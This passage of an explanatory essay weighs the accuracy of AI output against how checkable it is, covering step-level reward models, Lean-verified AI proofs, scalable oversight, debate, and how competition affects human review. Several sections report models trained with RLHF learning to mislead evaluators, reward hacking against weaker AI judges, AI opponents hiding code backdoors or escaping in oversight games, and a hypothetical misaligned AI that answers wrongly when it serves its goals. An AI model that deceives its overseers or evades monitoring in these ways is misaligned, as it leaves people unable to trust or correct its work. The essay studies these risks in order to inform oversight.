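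The argument doesn't extend easily to large language models. Their input is raw text, which has no columns with fixed meanings, and their output may be an essay or a program, which no short list of rules can write. Rudin accepts that complex models have a large advantage in computer vision, where the raw data are pixels, and says only that some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy. A chain of thought doesn't make a language model interpretable in Rudin's sense, because it leaves out any computation the model doesn't write down.

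### Rewarding correct steps

People can still check a language model's written solution one step at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested whether checking each step leads to better answers. They trained reward models, which score solutions, in two ways. Outcome supervision labels a whole solution by its final answer, while process supervision labels each step up to the first mistake.

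For process supervision, people labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to difficult maths problems. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the solution. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90, but if one falls to 30%, the score drops to 0.27. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score.

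The solutions chosen this way were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. Process supervision beat outcome supervision, and its lead grew as the reward models had more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, process supervision got 72.9% right, outcome supervision got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, which could have explained the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better. Part of its advantage is that grading by the final answer alone gives full marks to solutions that reach it by bad reasoning. But process supervision also did better than outcome supervision in which the large model graded whole solutions and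 could mark down bad reasoning, so showing a reward model where the mistake is seems to help in itself.

The paper's abstract describes this as training models to solve problems, but the researchers trained only the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment shows that checking steps is a better way to pick out correct solutions, but it didn't test whether a model rewarded for good steps would write more accurate or more legible solutions. An earlier study had found little difference between the two methods on grade-school maths.

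### Why rewards for answers took over

Reasoning models nevertheless came to depend mostly on rewards for the final result, partly because labeling individual steps is expensive. *Let's Verify Step by Step* needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems, whereas an answer key can grade any number of new solutions to the same problems for almost nothing.

Step graders are also easier to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step grader brings back the opportunities for gaming that automatic checks of the final answer had removed. Picking the best of many solutions can exploit a grader's weaknesses, but reinforcement learning does so much more, as it did with the sneaky prover. Existing step graders also typically failed on maths problems harder than those in two standard sets, and did worse than language models that simply criticized each step, according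 to a 2024 finding cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025).

Researchers tried to label steps without people. In one method, which *LeanPRM* (2026) traces to the 2023 system Math-Shepherd, a model restarts several times from each step of a solution, and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. If eight of ten restarts succeed after step three but only one of ten after step four, step four is probably wrong. But an invalid step can still get a good label if the model usually recovers from it.

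Some work from 2026 uses formal tools instead. *LeanPRM* trains a grader for ordinary written proofs, using step labels from the proof checker Lean. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned grader with code that checks each step against a declared type. Persuasive wording can't get a step past such a check, although a step can have the right type and still be wrong. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* found that formal rewards can raise accuracy and verifiability together.

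### Proofs that nobody has to follow

If a program can check the entire result, people don't need to follow how the solver found it to know whether it is correct. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the permanent adds all the terms, while the determinant subtracts some of them.

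Computers can calculate determinants quickly. The theorem implies that over ordinary numbers no such shortcut exists for permanents using only additions and multiplications. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that an n-by-n permanent needs at least

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some positive constant c and large enough n. Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k·log n), with logarithms to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n, the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.

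Anthropic released a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean code. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that no human mathematician had checked the release when it came out. Yet Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the proofs much more certain than a journal normally requires, because both come with Lean versions.

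Lean can provide this certainty because its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A developer can therefore train the solver purely for success, without giving up accuracy to make the correctness of its proofs checkable.

Computers can also check proofs quickly. One new kernel checks Lean's entire 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Kernels can have bugs, and in July 2026 two of them accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this required two unrelated bugs, one of which the developers had already fixed in the newest version. Lean's developers have since fixed the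 other and added more kernels, including one with a proof of its own consistency, so users can check the same proof with several kernels.

### What people must still check

As with the geometry conjectures that ChatGPT resolved, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for "natural numbers" by mistake. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

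People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. The best earlier lower bound for the permanent was already on the order of n² log n, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. If someone had defined "polynomial size" in VP ≠ VNP as "at most n² operations", Lean would accept a proof of something mathematicians had known for decades, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would mistake it for a breakthrough.

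For VP ≠ VNP, a person has to check several definitions, including those of a circuit, its size and the permanent. The person also has to check what happens in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and the theorem needs a different polynomial.

The definitions a reader must check can be long. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions out of more than 250,000 lines of code, so a reader could skip about 98% of the code. But the reader must be an expert, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

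Once people have agreed on a statement, software can check that the AI has proved that exact statement. Comparator, a tool listed on Reservoir, takes the statement from one file, the proof from another, and a list of permitted axioms. An AI that proved an easier theorem or assumed the difficult part would fail the check.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why the statement proved in Lean needs attention. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. So at most about 252 of the 722 papers, or 35%, have a Lean proof of their main theorem.

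A reader who relied only on the papers with Lean code would have avoided the three that OpenAI later retracted over a sign error, but would also have lost every correct result among the other 470. Requiring Lean code therefore leaves the reader with fewer usable results instead of making the solver less accurate.

Lean can confirm a theorem even when the written argument for it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof of the same claim.

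Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One written estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function, while its Lean counterpart needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. People who want to understand the result still need a legible proof.

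### Software tests

Programmers more often rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But even a function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

As with audited drafts, a long run of random tests without a failure is evidence that failures are rare. About 3,000 passes in a row give 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. This may be good enough for ordinary slips. But tests are not a sound checker, because a program with a backdoor that opens for one password in a billion would almost certainly pass them, and a model with access to the tests can write a program that handles only those inputs.

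A formal proof about a program can cover every input, but it depends on the specification just as a theorem depends on its statement. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, the proof may not cover the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions. Lean's developers worried about this with their proven kernel, so they made a second version in another programming language, where the same compiler bug is unlikely to occur.

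### When the trade disappears

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer and takes little computing power to run, an inaccurate solver can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. A solver that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100. Low accuracy then increases the computing power needed but adds no errors to the finished work.

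Small gaps in soundness can undo this. Let p be the solver's chance of success on each attempt and e the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every correct answer and the attempts are independent, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)e / [p + (1 − p)e].

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Solver right 20% of the time | Solver right 1% of the time |
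|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7% | 83.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A checker that accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers is excellent for the better solver, but it leaves errors in 9% of the weaker solver's accepted answers. Harder problems therefore need a sounder checker. Training the solver against the checker would make matters worse, as with the step graders.

The task must also be stated precisely, or the checker may certify the wrong thing, as with the empty list. And the AI needs enough capacity or computing power to be both accurate and checkable. With a classifier that can only draw a straight line, a developer may have to choose between the two, but a developer with spare computing power can use one model to solve a problem and another to explain the solution. Formal proofs also take extra effort. Anthropic's took about 1,000 lines of Lean for each page of the paper.

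Many tasks that don't meet these conditions have parts that do. A program can't prove that a legal brief is persuasive, but with access to court records it can check that every cited case exists and contains the words quoted from it. The lawyer then has to judge only whether the cases support the argument.

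## When the overseer is less capable than the AI

When no program can certify an AI's work, a person or another model has to judge it, and that overseer may be worse at the task than the AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their overseers "scalable oversight". Research on human-AI teams mostly concerns people who could do the task themselves, so its conclusions may not apply when the overseer is less capable than the AI.

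### Redoing the task is no longer a check

Under Bansal and colleagues' rule, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a user who is never wrong solves a case alone when the AI's confidence is below 75%. For an overseer who is right 70% of the time, the threshold falls to 45% (0.7 − 0.5/2 = 0.45). An AI choosing between two options is always at least 50% confident in the one it recommends, so this overseer accepts every recommendation. Higher stakes change little, because the threshold can't exceed the overseer's accuracy, so the overseer should accept a recommendation at 71% confidence even if the penalty for a mistake is a million points.

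Suppose an overseer who is 70% accurate redoes the task and compares answers with an AI that is 95% accurate. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32 of every 100 questions with two possible answers. The AI is right on 28.5 of those and the overseer on 3.5, so an overseer who always trusted their own answer would add about eight errors for each one they fixed.

An AI that was trying to get a bad answer accepted could also defeat the rule by simply stating 99% confidence.

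The overseer therefore needs evidence they can judge even when they couldn't have found the answer themselves, such as the line through the wall in the maze experiments. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the model or the people alone. But that study used a 2022 model, and people have less to contribute when they work with current ones.

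### Errors that get past the checker

An AI's rate of undetected errors is its error rate multiplied by the share of errors its checker misses. If a better AI makes half as many errors, half as many will go undetected only if the checker still misses the same share. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems and check each other's solutions. The checkers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them.

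This can cancel much of a gain in accuracy. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of two Gemma models, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.7%. The larger model remained more accurate, so the result only partly supports the case for a less accurate AI.

Nobody had trained those models to get past the checkers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favours answers that the reward model scores highly. Training can therefore reinforce errors that the raters miss.

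*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
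| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but its wrong programs often passed those tests.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The question-answering model saw only 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000, so it usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. When the critics fixed these problems in one of the three settings, accuracy rose along with the reward. They didn't repeat the tests with human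 evaluators or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues reply that cutting off long texts is common in practice, and that people short of time can't check a long article either.

The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. The question-answering results are still informative about an extreme case, where the reward can't depend on the evidence and training can do little except make answers more convincing.

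A later Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern without those faults, though with an AI judge. The researchers trained a model on maths problems using only approval from the judge, a weaker model, as the reward. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

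### Why a high catch rate isn't enough

Suppose a checker catches 90% of blunders and 10% of subtle errors. If 90% of an AI's errors are blunders, the checker catches 82% of errors overall. Now suppose the AI is trained on problems it can't solve, and training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Of every 100 wrong answers, 9 blunders and 9 subtle errors get through. If the AI's next wrong answers follow that mixture, half of them are subtle and the catch rate falls to 50%. After another round, 90% are subtle and the catch rate is 18%, even though the checker is as good at spotting each kind of error as it was at the start.

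On problems that the AI sometimes solves, the same training also reinforces correct answers, so total errors may fall. The danger is greatest when the AI can't solve the problem and the checker can't recognize a wrong answer.

A sound checker must reject every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter which errors the AI makes. An average catch rate describes only the mixture of errors in the test. Someone who measured a catch rate of 82% before training, and still relied on it after training had changed that mixture, would be badly misled.

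An overseer may not need perfect soundness if catching an AI once is enough to stop it. A checker with an independent 20% chance of catching each act of sabotage has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But the chances aren't independent if the AI has found a trick the checker always misses, because it can use that trick all ten times. And sometimes the first successful act does all the damage, so catching a later one doesn't help.

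### Is checking easier than producing?

The hope that a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI rests largely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the idea to software. A person would struggle to find subtle bugs in a large AI-written program, but if another model points out a possible bug, the person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

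Some of the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from choosing convenient examples. Sudoku belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists define as having solutions that are easy to check. Wei also mentions that a site like Instagram takes years to build, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. But using the site for a few minutes doesn't show that it is secure. The checker would have to rule out every security hole, since any one of them is enough for an attacker.

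Checking a solution can even be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. An overseer can get around this by asking for a program that obviously stops and rejecting anything else. This again trades accuracy for checkability, because the overseer rejects some programs that would have worked. The policy is good when a checkable solution exists and doesn't sacrifice too much accuracy.

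How well a checker detects errors also depends on what it knows. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a checker from a different family but the same size as the model being checked detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better, probably because they knew facts that the model being checked didn't. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models' ability to check solutions rose in line with their ability to solve the problems.

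A checker may also look for the wrong thing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied AI solutions that reach the answer to a science problem by a shortcut, such as finding a number by trial and error when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step in such a solution can be correct, so a checker looking for faulty steps would find none. AI judges asked to look for shortcuts tended to miss them on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

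### How far a weaker overseer can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how large a gap in ability oversight can bridge. They had language models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player rated d points below an opponent wins with a probability of

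1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. Because the games aren't evenly balanced between the two roles, Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. They then estimated how these ratings change with a model's general ability.

They used these estimates to study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps are safer, but every step has to succeed. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. The table shows the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps.

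| Game | What the overseer must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher estimated success rate than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The estimates fall further as the overseen system becomes stronger, though debate's levels off near 50%.

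These numbers aren't forecasts, because they come from lines fitted to the results of early-2025 models that researchers had instructed to play the adversary. General ability was measured with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. More capable models did better in that game because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no better hidden. The study gives stronger evidence that oversight depends heavily on the task than it does for any particular percentage.

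### Adding a critic

An overseer who can't find an error may still recognize it once a critic points it out. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one model learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the weaker judge. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more in practice than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

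This worked only when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even when the solution was correct. But the limit may also keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on programming and logic puzzles without training them. In three of five model pairings, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. The judge also accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. These conditions plausibly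 explain the result, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique helped about as much as a longer debate.

The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

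Debate can also help people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Each question had two options, so people went from worse than guessing to somewhat better. Hearing from a single AI adviser assigned to one of the sides didn't help. When several people voted, with some votes weighted more than others, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance.

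People's verdicts also depend on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side's speeches in AI debates about detective stories to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or unnecessary length. Among 369 people, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less, though a model trained against human judges might find more effective tactics.

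Scalable oversight protocols such as debate are still mostly a research topic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### When the overseer adds errors

An overseer may do better to leave an AI's answers alone if the AI is far more reliable. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that the human at the end of the chain is "fast becoming the weak link".

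In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and the majority answer of a few people got 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by their confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have reached only about 78%. By subtraction, the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28%.

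Help from the AI didn't make people much better at catching its mistakes. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. They gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The AI was GPT-5-mini, which is much weaker than current models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the fact-checking study estimated that accuracy would fall by more than three points if people made the final decisions.

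False alarms become a bigger problem as AI improves. An AI might be right 99.9% of the time, while its overseer catches half its errors, wrongly rejects 1% of its correct answers, and gets 70% of the redone answers right. By the longer formula in the first section, 0.36% of the finished work would then contain errors, compared with 0.1% if nobody intervened. To reduce errors, this overseer would have to reject fewer than about one in 860 correct answers. Making the AI's errors easier to spot would help only if it didn't also increase false alarms.

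For honest mistakes that do roughly equal harm, this is a strong argument for accuracy over checkability, but only if someone has measured the accuracy reliably. On tasks beyond the overseer's ability, a high score may come from judges the AI has learned to convince.

### Failures that accuracy doesn't prevent

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that one in a million of the same AI's answers would cause a disaster, and that the overseer stops half of these. Intervening adds about 2.6 ordinary errors per 1,000 answers, but it is still worthwhile if a disaster does more harm than about 5,300 ordinary errors. Even a weak overseer can prevent a disaster without knowing the right answer, by holding up a payment or refusing to run a program. The accept-or-solve model leaves out this option. The overseer still needs some evidence of which actions are dangerous,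 or the delays will do too much harm.

AI systems can also fail at the same time. If 1,000 separate systems each fail 0.1% of the time, about one is failing at any moment. If they are copies of one model with the same flaw, they might have the same average error rate but all work 99.9% of the time and then all fail at once. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists such shared failures among the reasons oversight that works for employees may not work for AI. It also warns that if AI systems help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring is no longer independent of them.

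High accuracy doesn't protect against an AI with misaligned aims, meaning goals that its developers didn't intend. Such an AI could answer correctly except when a wrong answer served its goals. Its good record would then make people more willing to trust the deliberately wrong answers. An overseer's catch rate on unintentional mistakes wouldn't show whether the overseer could detect deliberate ones.

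People can sometimes detect deception. On the 60 questions about hidden agendas in Xu and colleagues' study, they got 83.3% right and GPT-5-mini got 81.7%, a difference of one question. On SHADE-Arena, another of the deception tests, people got 42.2% and the AI 57.8%. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped people with several other tasks but not with any of the three deception tests. The researchers suspect this is because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

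## Whether competition for accuracy weakens human checking

An AI developer that gives up accuracy for checkability may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If so, competition could gradually wear down people's ability to catch AI errors. The argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers can see how accurate an AI is more easily than how checkable it is.
2. Checkability costs accuracy, computing power or time.
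3. Part of the harm from escaped errors falls on people who neither make nor buy the AI.
4. Developers therefore invest too little in checkability, and as AIs improve, users check less and lose the skill to check.

### When developers face a dilemma

Suppose two developers each earn 10 from similar products. Making a product checkable costs its developer 1. If only one product is checkable, some buyers switch to the kind they prefer, which moves 2 from one developer to the other. Each uncheckable product also costs each developer 2, because its uncaught errors make customers wary of AI in general.

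| | Buyers favour accuracy | Buyers favour checkability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither product is checkable | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one is checkable | 5 for its developer, 10 for the rival | 9 for its developer, 6 for the rival |
| Both are checkable | 9 each | 9 each |

When buyers favour accuracy, each developer earns more by leaving checkability out, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 9 if the rival's product is checkable, and 6 instead of 5 if it isn't. Both therefore end up with 6 when they could have had 9, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from agreeing to make their products checkable, but each would gain more by breaking the agreement if the other kept it. When buyers favour checkability, both developers provide it without any agreement.

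More generally, let k be the cost of making a product checkable, t the profit that a checkable product loses to an uncheckable rival, and h the harm that each uncheckable product does to each developer. Leaving checkability out pays if k + t is greater than h. The developers are worse off when both do it if 2h is greater than k. They face a dilemma only when

k/2 < h < k + t.

With k = 1 and t = 2, the dilemma arises when h is between 0.5 and 3, and an industry pledge can help there. If h is above 3, each developer makes its product checkable out of self-interest. If h is below 0.5, a pledge can't help because both developers prefer to go without checkability, even if the escaped errors do great harm to the public.

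### What buyers can see

Buyers often judge a tool by watching it work on an example. To measure how much this can hide, *The Checking Problem* tested four models, each in three set-ups, on six kinds of document work from financial firms, such as copying terms out of fund documents and reconciling accounts. In 57 of the 72 combinations, the tool got a whole case right in a single run, which is about what a buyer sees in a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and repeated runs, the same answer every time, quotations that appear in the source, and confidence figures that help separate right answers from wrong ones.

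Poor accuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures, so a demonstration is a bad guide to accuracy as well as checkability. One model got only 32% of the reconciliation answers right. It did about as well as chance at deciding whether the accounts balanced, so a buyer who asked only that question would still see a correct answer about half the time.

The study also estimated how much of the output a person would have to check, starting with the tool's lowest-confidence answers, to keep errors to at most 1% of the finished work.

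| | Plain tool | Cites sources and states confidence | Also checks its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Output a person must check | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Cases in which errors stayed within 1% | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Response time (seconds) | 9.7 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

For every 1,000 items, the tool that cites sources makes about 14 more errors than the plain one, but a person checks about 512 fewer items. If 10 errors escape, which is the 1% limit, the firm saves about 51 checks per escaped error. The firm therefore has a reason to choose the less accurate tool unless an escaped error costs it more than about 51 checks. This calculation favors the plain tool because it assumes that a person who checks all 1,000 items misses nothing.

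The accuracy gap is small enough to be due to chance. The 100% figure follows from the study's method, since a tool that states no confidence gives the reviewer no way to choose which outputs to check. In practice, a firm could learn which tasks the plain tool does reliably. For example, every model copied fields perfectly in every set-up, so checking all of that work would be wasteful. On summaries of real filings, stated confidence separated right from wrong barely better than a coin toss.

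The study's sole author chose the standards from professional judgment and collected no data on what firms pay. Still, a regulated firm that must pay people to review AI output can see the cost of poor checkability in its wage bill. The claim that buyers ignore checkability is more plausible for customers who don't track the time they spend checking.

### A tax as a delay

A developer may worry less about the extra cost of a checkable model than about how far behind its rivals it would fall. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a checkable model needs m times as much computing for the same capability, the developer can offer that capability at the original cost after

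12 × ln(m) / ln(13) months.

Doubling the computing is therefore equivalent to a delay of about 3.2 months. The 2.5-fold increase in the invented example of the monitorability tax is equivalent to a delay of 4.3 months. If prices fell by only a factor of three each year, a doubling would be equivalent to a delay of 7.6 months.

The conversion assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate, that they fall in proportion to computing, and that checkable models get cheaper as fast as other models do. The last assumption could easily be wrong. If some of the savings come from letting models do more of their reasoning internally, a developer who wants readable reasoning has to give up those savings, and the multiple m would grow. If m doubled every year, the developer would fall another 3.2 months behind each year.

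The conversion also doesn't work for every kind of tax. More computing might not have restored the accuracy lost in the prover-verifier experiments. With formal proofs, the delay is only the time it takes to write the proof in a form that a computer can check.

Three months is short compared with the time it takes to write a law, but a developer could lose many customers in that time if they switch to whichever model is newest. In the payoff model, k would be small and t large.

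### Who bears the harm

Customers would have good reason to pay for checkability if they suffered all the harm from errors that checkers miss and knew how large that harm was. But a security hole in a program can harm the people whose data it stores, and a missed tumour harms the patient more than the hospital that bought the AI.

Liability could make the firms responsible bear some of this harm. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, asks whether professionals could show that they can still catch an AI's mistakes by accepting liability for them. Clients can't judge this ability from the work itself, because the AI makes nearly everyone's work look good. A promise to pay for errors is more informative, since it costs professionals less if they let fewer errors through.

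Liability is weaker because the client has to prove fault. For legal research, Bauer assumes that clients can do this half the time, so a professional who owes exactly the client's loss pays only half of it on average. A contract could make up the difference by promising twice the loss, but courts in some countries refuse to enforce such a promise because they regard it as a penalty. The professional could instead keep better records, so that clients can prove fault more often. This would also make the work easier to check, so liability could encourage checkability directly.

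But a promise doesn't help if the firm can't afford to keep it. Bauer gives the example of child protection, where the possible harm far exceeds what a small provider could pay. The claim that others bear part of the harm therefore looks sound, though how much they bear varies widely between professions.

### Whether people check less

The longest-running evidence about checking comes from one software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

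| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company as a whole produced before the change, it produced 310 afterward, partly because it had more developers. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were checking more code in total, but output grew much faster than review did.

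This differs from the mechanism in the argument, in which users grow careless because the AI is usually right. Reviewers at this company didn't treat AI-written code more leniently. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the ones written with AI were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. The reviewers were short of time, which could happen even with a perfectly checkable AI if it produced enough work. Checkability would still help by letting each reviewer check more work.

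Quality didn't fall on the available measures. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is important evidence against the argument, because human review became much less thorough without any visible rise in errors. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for.

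But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and an undiscovered security hole doesn't affect either measure. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its developers' spending on it.

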